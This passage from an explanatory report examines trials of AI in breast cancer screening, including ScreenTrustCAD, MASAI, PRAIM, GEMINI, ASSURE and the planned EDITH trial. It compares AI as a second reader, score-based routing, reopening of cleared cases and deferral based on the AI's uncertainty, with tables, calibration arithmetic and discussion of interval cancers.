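| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist and the AI would have found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women, but the hospital would have discussed 21% more cases. (Sossavi and colleagues list this as a 21% fall in discussions, but the trial's counts show a rise.) The AI alone would have found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists with about half the recalls, but no person would have looked at about 94% of the mammograms.

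A later analysis, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025), used data from 54,991 women to examine how flags from different readers were treated in the discussions.

| Who flagged the case | Cases | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
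| The AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Both radiologists but not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34%) |

The radiologists were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one colleague as a woman flagged only by the AI. Among the women recalled, however, those flagged only by the AI were over six times as likely to have cancer. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports a narrower gap for invasive cancers alone, at 13% of recalled women flagged only by the AI and 3% of those flagged by one radiologist. These figures alone do not establish that the radiologists distrusted the AI or should have recalled more of its cases.

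The figures do not show whether the radiologists were right to dismiss most of the AI's flags. The 22% positive predictive value covers only the 86 flags they found most convincing, not the 1,800 they dismissed. If 2 of those 1,800 women had cancer, the radiologists were right to dismiss the flags, but if 50 did, they were far too sceptical, and the recall rate and positive predictive value would be the same in both cases. The AI correctly located all 19 of the cancers that only it had flagged, but this may also reflect selection, since radiologists are more likely to recall a woman when the marked spot looks suspicious to them.

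According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the team acknowledges another explanation, that the cases only the AI flagged may have had subtler signs. The trial's design could also have made radiologists more sceptical than they would be in routine use, because when they discussed a case only the AI had flagged, they knew two colleagues had found nothing. In a service where the AI replaces the second reader, only one colleague would have judged the case normal.

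The low yields in the table are more informative than the high one. Of the 360 women recalled after both radiologists but not the AI flagged them, 9 (2.5%) had cancer. If the discussions picked out the most suspicious cases, the least suspicious of the 360 must have had a chance of cancer below that average. The radiologists probably gave too much weight to two colleagues agreeing and too little to the AI's negative result. The low yield is better evidence of a mistake than the low recall rate for AI flags, and the mistake led to unnecessary recalls rather than missed cancers.

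Follow-up of the 1,800 dismissed women could show how many cancers the discussions missed. Dembrower's team planned to follow the participants for 23 months, and the analysis of interval cancers was still to come in March 2025, according to AuntMinnie. The team does not appear to have published it since. It could not compare interval cancer rates between reading arrangements, because every woman had all three readings. The hospital has replaced one of its two readers with the software, according to a Lunit announcement in Imaging Technology News (2024).

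### How far human and AI misses overlap

An AI is most useful as a second reader if it misses different cancers from the first reader. The retrospective study by Kelly and colleagues is large enough to measure this, with 115,973 women from five British services, of whom 2,001 had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. The AI flagged 54.1% of these cancers, and the first human reader flagged 43.7%. The AI also raised slightly more false alarms, with a specificity of 94.3% against the reader's 95.2%.

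The original service had missed all 336 of the study's interval cancers at screening. The AI flagged 25.0% of them and missed the rest. The 25% overstates how many it detected, because the AI also flagged almost 6% of women without cancer and would have flagged about that share of interval cancers by chance. It marked the cancer's precise location in 58% of the interval cancers it flagged, or about 15% of the total.

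In a second British study, *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, which covers 306,839 mammograms, an AI flagged a higher share of interval cancers (41.2%). The share was highest among women with dense breasts (46.8%). But the records contain only 1.2 interval cancers per 1,000 women, compared with England's usual rate of about 3, so they may be missing many cases. A service could also raise the share by lowering the AI's threshold, which would flag more healthy women.

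Many interval cancers leave no visible sign on the earlier mammogram. Subelack and colleagues found this in 69% of the Swiss cases they reviewed. If the proportion is similar in Britain, the 15% that the AI located could be a substantial share of the visible cancers.

Kelly's team also compared a human reader paired with the AI against two human readers. The human and the AI flagged 231 cancers that the two humans had missed, but would have missed 40 that the two humans flagged. About nine in ten cancers in both groups were invasive or high-grade DCIS, so the additional cancers found with the AI were not mainly slow-growing.

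These counts describe what the readers flagged before arbitration. Neither human reader had flagged the 231 cancers, so they must have surfaced after the original screen. In the AI arm of Warren's study, 124 cancers that surfaced later went to arbitration or straight to recall, and only 31 were recalled. At that rate, about 58 of the 231 would be recalled.

In Warren's data, two human readers both missed 320 of the 723 cancers, while one human and the AI both missed 250. Replacing the second reader with the AI thus removed about a fifth of the shared misses but still left a third of all the cancers unflagged. After arbitration, the human arm had missed 376 cancers and the AI arm 367, so most of the benefit of having a different kind of reader was lost at that step.

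The AI's advantage over human readers was clearest at a woman's first screen, when there are no earlier mammograms to compare. In Kelly's study, the first human reader marked 11.8% of these women for recall and the AI marked 7.1%, yet the AI flagged slightly more cancers (10.0 against 9.2 per 1,000). At later screens, the AI still flagged more cancers but also marked more women for recall than the human readers. This suggests that some of its extra false alarms come from not using earlier images, a limitation developers could try to fix.

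There is less evidence on what kinds of cancer each reader misses. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examines 26 cancers on which Lunit's AI and human readers had disagreed. The cancers came from 1,829 examinations that radiologists had read for earlier research, and fourteen radiologists described each one. The 15 cancers that the AI had missed were small, with a median size of 9 mm, and the radiologists often saw no lesion. The 11 that human readers had missed had a median size of 21 mm and more often contained suspicious calcifications.

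Van Winkel's team suggests that the human readers did not notice the cancers they missed, while the AI tended to detect the ones it missed but score them below the threshold, sometimes only just. If so, a lower threshold would catch some of the cancers the AI missed, and a second look might catch some that the human readers missed. The sample is too small to settle this. Ten of the 11 cancers that human readers missed came from one hospital, a single radiologist measured the sizes, and the 14 radiologists often disagreed about what they saw.

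### What the EDITH trial can settle

England's EDITH trial will test an AI reader on a much larger scale. The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) reports that the trial will examine whether AI can replace one of the two people who read each mammogram, and that it is open to women aged 50 to 71 who attend routine screening. The universities of Cambridge and Warwick lead the trial, and Zhang reports £10 million in funding from the National Institute for Health and Care Research.

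Recruitment began in November 2026 at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of 30 planned sites. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) confirms that it was under way in early December. The trial has no results yet. Zhang writes that the NHS will change its screening only if the evidence shows that reading with AI is as safe and effective as current practice. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the start of recruitment in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, but warns that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

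EDITH's sites will probably use a wider range of X-ray machines than Warren's two centres, where nearly all the images came from Hologic machines, and this could change how an AI performs. In Kelly's study, the AI flagged 6.3% of women scanned on an older Hologic model and 10.9% on a newer one. Siemens machines make up 16% of those in the NHS programme but supplied only 0.9% of the images used to train Google's system. On Siemens images, the AI arm in Warren's study caught fewer cancers than the human arm, although there were only 35 cancers to compare.

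Whether EDITH can show a fall in interval cancers may depend on how often its arbitrators act on the AI's findings. At England's usual rate, 700,000 women would develop about 2,100 interval cancers. If half of the women had an AI as one of their readers, and it prevented 3% of their interval cancers (its net gain after arbitration in Warren's study), that half would have about 30 fewer than the other half. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. If arbitrators acted on the roughly 15% of interval cancers that the AI can locate, the difference would be about 160, which chance would rarely produce.

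An answer is some years away. If recruitment takes the planned three years, the last women will join in late 2029, and their interval cancers could appear until late 2032.

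## Extra review triggered by an AI suspicion score

A screening service can use an AI's suspicion score to decide in advance how many people will read a set of images (routing), or to send a case back for review after people have already cleared it (reopening). In a large Swedish trial, a method built around routing cut the number of readings by 44% with no sign of more interval cancers. In three European studies, reopening led to the diagnosis of roughly 0.7 to 1 extra cancers per 1,000 women, including a few that arbitrators had dismissed.

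Routing and reopening carry different risks. Routing saves work by removing the second reader from low-scoring cases, so it can miss cancers that reader would have caught. Reopening keeps every existing reading and can only add recalls, whereas arbitration can only cancel them. A cancer that both readers missed can still be found if the AI gives the case a high score.

### How the MASAI trial assigned readers

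The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure. Software called Transpara scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The second reader could see the first reader's decision, as is normal in that region. Radiologists could take difficult cases to a consensus meeting.

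The software was meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but in the trial only 7.2% scored 10. Those few contained most of the cancers that screening found, as the AI group's counts from the trial's first 80,000 women show:

| AI score | Examinations | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
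| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |

Second readers would find few additional cancers in low-scoring examinations because cancer is so rare in them. In the English cohort, second readers added about one cancer for every ten that the first readers found. At that rate, second readings of the 36,815 examinations with scores of 1 to 9 would have added three or four cancers, or roughly one per 10,000 readings, compared with about one per 1,280 in the English services. The true number could be somewhat higher, because cancers with low scores may also be harder for a single reader to spot.

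Part of the concentration at score 10 arose because the trial's rules had radiologists look harder at those examinations. But the pattern also appears in past Norwegian mammograms. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the screen-detected cancers in those mammograms and 45.0% of the interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the women who later developed an interval cancer would have had one reader. A newer version raised the share of screen-detected cancers at score 10 to 93.5% but left the share of interval cancers almost unchanged, at 44.5%, so the update improved the software only on cancers that radiologists already find.

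### What happened to interval cancers

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report the screening results. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, add the interval cancers from at least two years of follow-up.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
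|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Screen-detected cancers | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Chance could easily explain the difference in interval cancers (p = 0.41). MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so it tested whether the new method is worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin, which the team had set at 20% more interval cancers. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the results fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, just inside the margin. The trial therefore rules out a large increase but leaves open whether there was any decrease,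 although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announces the result as 12% fewer interval cancers.

Sensitivity was significantly higher in the AI group (p = 0.031), but this is weaker evidence of fewer misses than it seems. The trial counted every interval cancer as a miss, so screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. Random groups of this size should contain similar numbers of women with cancer, yet the AI group had 65 more diagnoses. Many of those 65 presumably match cancers in the control group that nobody had found by the end of follow-up. Finding such cancers raises the AI group's sensitivity without preventing any interval cancers during the two-year follow-up, and some of these cancers might never have caused harm.

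The types of cancer are mixed evidence on whether the AI group's extra cancers were early finds. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 had the lowest grade, but 21 belonged to molecular types with a poorer outlook, and there was no increase in low-grade DCIS. The AI group's interval cancers also included fewer large tumours (38 against 48) and fewer of the types with a poorer outlook (43 against 59), though the team gave these counts only as a description. Results from the next screening round would help settle the question, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to discover if its extra ones were early finds.

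### Why MASAI cannot isolate the effect of routing

The routing rule cannot explain the 76 extra screen-detected cancers. Women with a score of 10 had two readers, like everyone in the control group, and about 92% of the AI group had only one. Removing the second reader may cause a few cancers to be missed, and would not by itself increase the number found.

The gain more likely came from other help that the AI group's radiologists had. They could see each examination's score while they read. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also turn on marks around suspicious spots once they had looked at the images unaided. The most suspicious 1% of examinations carried an extra label, with an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. (The radiologists still cleared about 61% of these women.)

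Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores. They expected that knowing how common cancer was at each score would help radiologists miss fewer cancers among high scores and raise fewer false alarms among low ones. They also suggest that the radiologists improved with practice, pointing out that the increase in cancer detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial.

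MASAI therefore tested routing together with the marks and visible scores, and how routing would perform without them is unknown. To measure the effect of omitting second readings, a trial would have to compare MASAI's method with double reading in which the radiologists see the same scores and marks. MASAI also used only one make of X-ray machine, one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists. Only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read alone.

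The 44% workload figure is based on the number of readings, and nobody timed them. In a service that uses single reading, the same rule would instead add a second reading for about 7% of women.

### An alert after the radiologist has cleared the case

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of the reopening of examinations in Germany that covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and for each examination a radiologist could choose a viewer with AI support or the usual software. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI viewer. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the AI viewer.

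The viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations, 59% of those in the AI group, as normal in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had a "safety net". The radiologist first read the images without AI marks. If they found nothing, the viewer showed an alert and marked the suspicious area, and they had to keep or change their decision.

In the AI group, 3,959 examinations scored high enough for the safety net. Radiologists had already flagged many of these, so the alert appeared in only 2,233. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also sent 8,032 examinations to a consensus conference although the AI had tagged them as normal.

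| | Safety-net alerts shown | Normal-tagged cases sent to consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 2,233 | 8,032 |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers | 204 | 20 |
| Cancers per 100 examinations | 9.1 | 0.25 |
| Cancers per 100 recalls | 38 | 1 |

An alert was thus about 37 times as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis as a consensus discussion of a normal-tagged case. This ratio does not fairly compare how well the AI and the radiologists correct each other, because the alerts went to the cases the AI ranked most suspicious and the normal tags to those it ranked least suspicious. Few normal-tagged cases were cancers, so the gap would be large even if radiologists were excellent at spotting the AI's mistakes.

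Both counts also leave out cancers that nobody found. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and some of the women flagged may have had cancer. Other women may have had a cancer that the AI tagged as normal and both radiologists overlooked, which only follow-up or an audit could reveal.

The figure of 204 may also overstate the safety net's benefit. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but an alert could appear when one radiologist had cleared the case, and in Germany a single suspicious reading is enough to trigger a consensus conference. If the other radiologist had flagged the same woman, she would have reached the conference without the alert.

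PRAIM offers weak evidence that a normal tag can make radiologists less watchful. The AI also scored the control group's examinations, and screening found 25 cancers among the 107,164 it classed as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. The rate among normal-tagged examinations in the AI group was 0.13 per 1,000. The numbers are small, and the difference could have arisen because some radiologists used the AI viewer to get through the normal-tagged examinations quickly and then switched to their usual software for the rest.

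That habit was a problem for the whole study because it left the control group with more of the suspicious cases. The team learned of it during data collection and changed its analysis to give the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group. After this adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. The AI group also had slightly fewer recalls (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000). About 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 were DCIS, so the concern about overdiagnosis is stronger here than in MASAI.

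Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the normal-tagged examinations. The AI group would have missed the 20 cancers and avoided the 1,905 recalls, or about 95 for each cancer missed. Its detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's.

### When a middling score counts as uncertainty

PRAIM's method comes from a study by Leibig and colleagues (2022), who called it decision referral. It uses two thresholds. A score below the lower one counts as a confident all-clear, a score above the upper one counts as a confident suspicion, and a case with a score in between goes to a radiologist as uncertain. Eisemann and colleagues report that, in old data, combining the AI with radiologists this way did better than either alone.

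PRAIM used one model to tag examinations as normal and another to trigger the safety net for suspicious ones. The developers tuned the first to miss few cancers and the second to raise few false alarms. They chose the thresholds on older German examinations, aiming to tag about 60% as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. Radiologists got no advice on the remaining examinations, about two in five. They still read every examination, so PRAIM tested decision referral as a source of prompts, not as a way to let the AI decide cases alone.

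Using the score this way requires no separate uncertainty estimate, but it suits yes-or-no questions better than a choice among many diagnoses. Even in screening, reviewing middling scores does not catch every doubtful case, because an AI that misses a tumour may give the images a very low score.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. Transpara gave a score of 2 to a 65-year-old woman with a fast-growing triple-negative cancer, a type that lacks the three receptors doctors most often target with drugs. Only one of the two radiologists saw the cancer. Under MASAI's rule, she would have had one reader, and whether her cancer was found would have depended on which radiologist that was. Under decision referral, such a low score would probably have counted as a confident all-clear, which would have been wrong.

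### Reopening cases after two readers and an arbitrator

In PRAIM, an alert appeared as soon as one radiologist had cleared the images. In GEMINI, a Scottish study, the extra review came only after the whole human process had finished. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran an AI during ordinary double reading and arbitration without showing the readers its results. If the readers decided against recall but the AI recommended it, two or three senior readers reviewed the images with the suspicious areas outlined.

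Among 10,889 women, the AI sent 1,345 cases (12.4%) back for extra review. The senior readers recalled 55 of these women, 11 of whom had cancer. Seven of the cancers were invasive and four were DCIS, three of them high grade.

Four of the 11 women had already been through arbitration, so an arbitrator had probably cancelled a correct recall. At the same rate, the arbitrators in the English cohort would have dismissed about 300 cancers in a year, between the estimates of 50 and 1,000 from the Norwegian and Dutch rates. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only four cases. The senior readers also had instructions to recall women with subtle changes, so they may have used a lower threshold for recall than the arbitrators.

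About 90% of the extra reviews took less than a minute. For just over half of the women who were not recalled, reviewers decided against recall because earlier mammograms looked much the same. Like Google's system, this AI had not used the earlier images.

Lehnen's team reopened cases in a similar way at a German screening unit. Two radiologists read the mammograms of 15,356 women without seeing the AI's results, and any examination with an AI score of 10 then went to the consensus conference. This raised the number of cases discussed from 1,403 to 2,264 and led to the detection of 10 more cancers.

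| | PRAIM | Lehnen and colleagues | GEMINI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had cleared the case | At least one reader | Two readers | Two readers, or an arbitrator |
| Cases reopened | 2,233 (0.9% of women) | 861 (5.6%) | 1,345 (12.4%) |
| Women recalled | 541 | 149 | 55 |
| Cancers | 204 | 10 | 11 |
| Cases reopened per cancer | 11 | 86 | 122 |
| Recalls per cancer | 2.7 | 15 | 5 |

PRAIM reopened the fewest cases for each cancer, probably because its threshold was very high and some of its cases had passed only one reader. The figures for the other two studies are close to ScreenTrustCAD's, where radiologists discussed about 99 AI-only flags for each cancer. Even GEMINI's 122 reopened cases per cancer is far below the 1,280 second readings per extra cancer in England, although two or three people looked at each reopened case.

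Reviewers also differ in how readily they recall women. The German conference recalled 17% of the reopened cases and the Scottish reviewers recalled 4%, yet the Scottish study found slightly more extra cancers per 1,000 women. The studies also used different software and screened different populations, so this doesn't prove that the German radiologists recalled too many women.

In GEMINI, the yield of extra review fell quickly as the threshold dropped. A stricter threshold would have sent 896 cases for extra review, including 10 of the 11 cancers. The lower threshold added 449 reviews, which led to ten recalls and found one more cancer. A service short of senior readers could use the stricter threshold with little loss in cancer detection.

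The cancers found by reopening cases may be less dangerous than those it misses. In Lehnen's study, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI had flagged were slow-growing and hormone-sensitive. Radiologists found 13 cancers that the AI had scored below 10, and four of them were triple-negative. The extra cancers in GEMINI looked more serious, since one of the seven invasive ones was of the highest grade and the other six were of the middle grade. Both samples are small, and neither study has yet shown an effect on interval cancers.

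De Vries and colleagues also simulated a way to offset the extra reviews. If the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader that a woman was healthy, the whole scheme would need 19% to 31% fewer readings than ordinary double reading, depending on how many people reviewed the reopened cases. This estimate assumes that readers would behave the same when working with the AI. It also applies only to women whose images the AI can read, and it rejected about 10%. The 11 cancers, by contrast, came from real recalls. Some of the authors worked for Kheiron, the company that makes the software, but the Scottish team did its analysis where the company had no access.

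### A second expert in American practices

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each case, so reopening a case adds a second reader rather than a third. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026) report on this arrangement at 109 sites in four states in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*. Their study, ASSURE, tested two changes together. The first was that the radiologist saw the AI's marks and a rating of how suspicious the images were. The second was that a breast imaging specialist reviewed the case if the radiologist did not recall a woman whose score was above a threshold. If the specialist agreed with the AI, the specialist discussed the case with the first radiologist, who made the final decision.

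Specialists reviewed 16,763 of 208,891 examinations, or 8.0%. Cancer detection rose from 4.59 to 5.58 per 1,000 after the sites introduced the AI. The recall rate rose from 10.6% to 11.1%, or about six additional recalls for each additional cancer detected.

ASSURE had no concurrent control group. It compared examinations from August to December 2022 with earlier ones from September 2021 to May 2022, so any other change between those periods could have affected the result. The team limited this risk by including only radiologists who had read in both periods. The gain remained after adjustment for age, race, breast density and radiologist, at 1.29 cancers per 1,000, but the confidence interval was wide (0.35 to 2.23). All nine authors were employees of, shareholders in or consultants to DeepHealth, which makes the software. The study has no data on interval cancers.

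Louis and colleagues state that they could not separate the effect of the specialist's review from that of the AI's marks, so their figures give only a rough range for the review's yield. If the review accounted for the entire difference between the periods, it would have found about 207 cancers, or one for every 81 cases reviewed. That is plausible given the German and Scottish yields, especially since only one person had cleared these images.

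But the marks alone could also explain much of the gain. Louis and colleagues cite an earlier test of the same software without the specialist's review, in which radiologists' sensitivity rose from 80.8% to 89.6%. The same improvement in practice would raise cancer detection by about 11%, about half of the 21.6% increase that ASSURE measured. Test readings often differ from daily work, so the true share could be well above or below half.

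ASSURE nevertheless concludes that reviewing 8% of cases brings nearly the full benefit of double reading for less than a tenth of the added effort. The study cannot support that claim for the review itself. A practice deciding whether to pay specialists for these reviews would need to know how many cancers the specialists find after the first radiologist has seen the AI's marks. The simplest way to find out would be to count the women recalled only after the specialist's review and check how many of them had cancer.

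## Deferring cases by the AI's own uncertainty

When an AI defers the cases with the highest uncertainty estimates, human readers see more of its errors than they would in a random sample of the same size. In a Dutch study of old mammograms, the AI could decide 38% of examinations alone with almost the same results as double reading. But deferral can't catch confident errors, which made up between about half and nine tenths of all the AI's errors in tests on other kinds of images, depending partly on how many cases it deferred.

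### How software calculates uncertainty

Most uncertainty estimates start from the probability that the AI gives to each possible answer. Entropy measures how evenly the AI spreads that probability across the answers. If the AI gives cancer a probability of p and no cancer a probability of 1 − p, the entropy in bits is:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

| Probability of cancer | Entropy (bits) |
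|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 |

For a yes-or-no question, entropy is highest when the two answers are equally likely, and it is the same at probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Deferring every case above 0.47 bits therefore means deferring every case with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. An entropy threshold thus works much like the band of middle scores that counted as uncertain in the German PRAIM study.

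A case can have low entropy without being low risk. *BI-RADS prediction of mammographic masses using uncertainty information* (2025) puts masses with a 10% to 50% probability of malignancy in category 4b of BI-RADS, the scale on which radiologists grade breast findings. Doctors usually biopsy such masses, yet a 10% probability of malignancy gives an entropy of only 0.47 bits.

A single probability also hides whether different models would agree on it. Developers can train several models, or run one model many times while randomly switching off parts of it (a method called Monte Carlo dropout), and compare the results. Here are two pairs of models with the same average prediction:

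| Probabilities from the two models | Entropy of the average | Average of the two entropies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the first pair disagrees, as the last column shows. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning*, Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues (2026) define total uncertainty as the entropy of the models' average probabilities. They divide it into data uncertainty, which is the average of the models' separate entropies, and model uncertainty, which is the difference between the total and that average. Model uncertainty is zero only when every model gives the same probabilities. In principle, better training could reduce model uncertainty but not data uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the image itself.

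The two women in the introduction with suspicion scores of 2% illustrate this on a smaller scale. The entropy of the average is 0.14 bits for both. Model uncertainty is 0.0015 bits for the woman whose five scores ranged from 1% to 3%, and 0.038 bits, about 25 times as much, for the other, whose scores ranged from 0% to 9%.

Different uncertainty measures often select similar cases. *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification* (Verboom, Kroes and colleagues, 2024) compared the variance of repeated noisy runs with the entropy of their average on 6,477 suspicious regions from Dutch mammograms. At the radiologists' specificity, the AI recognised 92.1% of all malignant regions. Among the half of regions with the lowest uncertainty, it recognised 96.9% of malignant regions when one measure selected the half and 97.1% when the other did.

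A user can get a third kind of estimate by asking a chatbot-style model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. This requires no access to the model's inner workings, but the number is generated text like the rest of the answer, and may have little relation to how often the model is right.

An uncertainty estimate can also fail completely. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, Sharma (2026) gave a brain tumour classifier an extra output trained to report confidence. Within a few rounds of training, that output was almost the same for every image, whether or not the classifier was right. Sharma replaced it with the entropy of the predictions from 20 noisy runs.

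### Calibration, coverage and the errors that remain

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of its predictions at 80% confidence are correct. At a given threshold, a model defers too few cases if it is overconfident and too many if it is underconfident.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort predictions into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 80 right, and another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 10 points and 0 points, so the calibration error is 5 points.

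Developers can often improve calibration without making the model more accurate. Sharma's two networks were underconfident, and rescaling their outputs with a single number cut the calibration error from about 7 points to 2 without changing any diagnosis. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) trained a medical model to give a probability for each listed answer instead of writing its answer as text. Calibration error fell by up to a factor of ten, while accuracy stayed about the same.

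Deferral needs an uncertainty estimate that ranks wrong predictions as more uncertain than correct ones, and calibration alone does not guarantee this. Six in 1,000 women in the introductory example have cancer, so an AI that gave every woman a probability of 0.6% would be perfectly calibrated. But every case would have the same entropy, so the AI would have no basis for choosing which to defer. Rescaling all the confidence values to calibrate them usually leaves the ranking unchanged.

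To judge deferral, a hospital needs to know the coverage and the error rate among the cases the AI retains:

retained error rate = errors in cases the AI decides ÷ cases the AI decides

*Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues, November 2026) used two images from each of 811 patients at a Brazilian cancer institute. The AI averaged its scores for the two images to decide whether the finding was malignant, and it was wrong about 94 patients (11.6%). After it deferred the 80 patients with the least confident averages, 67 errors remained among the other 731, a retained error rate of 9.2% at 90.1% coverage. Deferring 80 patients at random would have left about 85 errors.

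The team then also based deferral on the difference between the two images' scores, but this hardly helped. The main model still made 67 errors at 90% coverage, and it made 42 instead of 43 at 80% coverage. A second type of model made 64 errors instead of 65 at 90% coverage.

Arithmetic explains part of this. If the average of two probabilities is 0.95, neither can be below 0.90, so they can't differ by more than 0.10. Large disagreements are possible only when the average is closer to 0.5, and deferral by confidence already picks out those patients. Nazarov and colleagues leave open whether a more flexible way of using disagreement would help.

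The overall error rate among retained cases can also obscure missed cancers, the errors that matter most. With a cut-off that the team had fixed in advance on separate patients, the AI retained 94.1% of patients with benign findings and 83.4% of those with cancer. That difference is helpful because the AI deferred a larger share of the patients with cancer, who made up 58% of the deferred group but only 33% of all patients. Even so, the AI called 46 of the 221 retained cancers benign. Those 46 patients were 17% of all 265 with cancer, and under this scheme nobody would have looked at their images again.

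### The Dutch test in breast screening

The most relevant test for screening is the 2025 study by Verboom's team. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the team used 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht from 2003 to 2018. Two radiologists had originally read each examination. The team set its thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half.

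In *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, Verboom's team tested eight measures of uncertainty in mammography software. The software finds suspicious regions, gives each a probability of malignancy, and combines these into a score from 1 to 100 for the whole examination. Some measures used repeated noisy runs and others used the probability directly. Each considered either the most suspicious region or all regions. Three let the AI decide some examinations alone without worsening the results. The best was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region. Simple measures did at least as well as those that needed more computing.

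| Strategy | Examinations read by radiologists | Recalls per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 100% | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| AI decides when certain | 61.9% | 23.6 | 6.6 |
| AI decides everything | 0% | 52.8 | about the same as double reading |
| AI clears low scores, radiologists read the rest | 91.1% | about the same as double reading | about the same as double reading |

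The uncertainty measure identified examinations that the AI handled better. In the group marked as certain, an examination with cancer had a 96% chance of scoring higher than one without, compared with 87% in the uncertain group. The AI found 85.4% of the cancers in the certain group, close to the radiologists' 88.9%. Cancer was about as common in the certain group (9.8 per 1,000 examinations) as in the uncertain group (8.6 per 1,000), so the measure wasn't simply marking healthy examinations as certain.

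The gap between 61.9% and 91.1% probably overstates the benefit of measuring uncertainty. The strategy based on low scores let the AI clear women but not recall them, so it could not offset the cancers it wrongly cleared by detecting others. The uncertainty strategy let the AI do both, and the AI alone made 19% of the recalls. A fairer comparison would use a score-based strategy that lets the AI decide cases at both ends of the scale and defers those in the middle.

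When the AI deferred an examination, Verboom's team used the decision the original radiologists had made while also reading all the easier cases. If radiologists read only the deferred examinations, they would see a larger share of women with dense breasts and might read differently. Deferred examinations might also take longer to read than average. The team did not measure reading time, so it is unclear whether reading 38% fewer examinations would save 38% of the work, and it may save less.

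The dataset also contained too few interval cancers to show whether the strategy would prevent or cause them. As in the London study of AI as a second reader, the AI could do better than the original radiologists only on cancers they had missed, and there were 34 interval cancers in the whole dataset, or about 17 in the half used for testing.

### The cancer that the AI marked as certain

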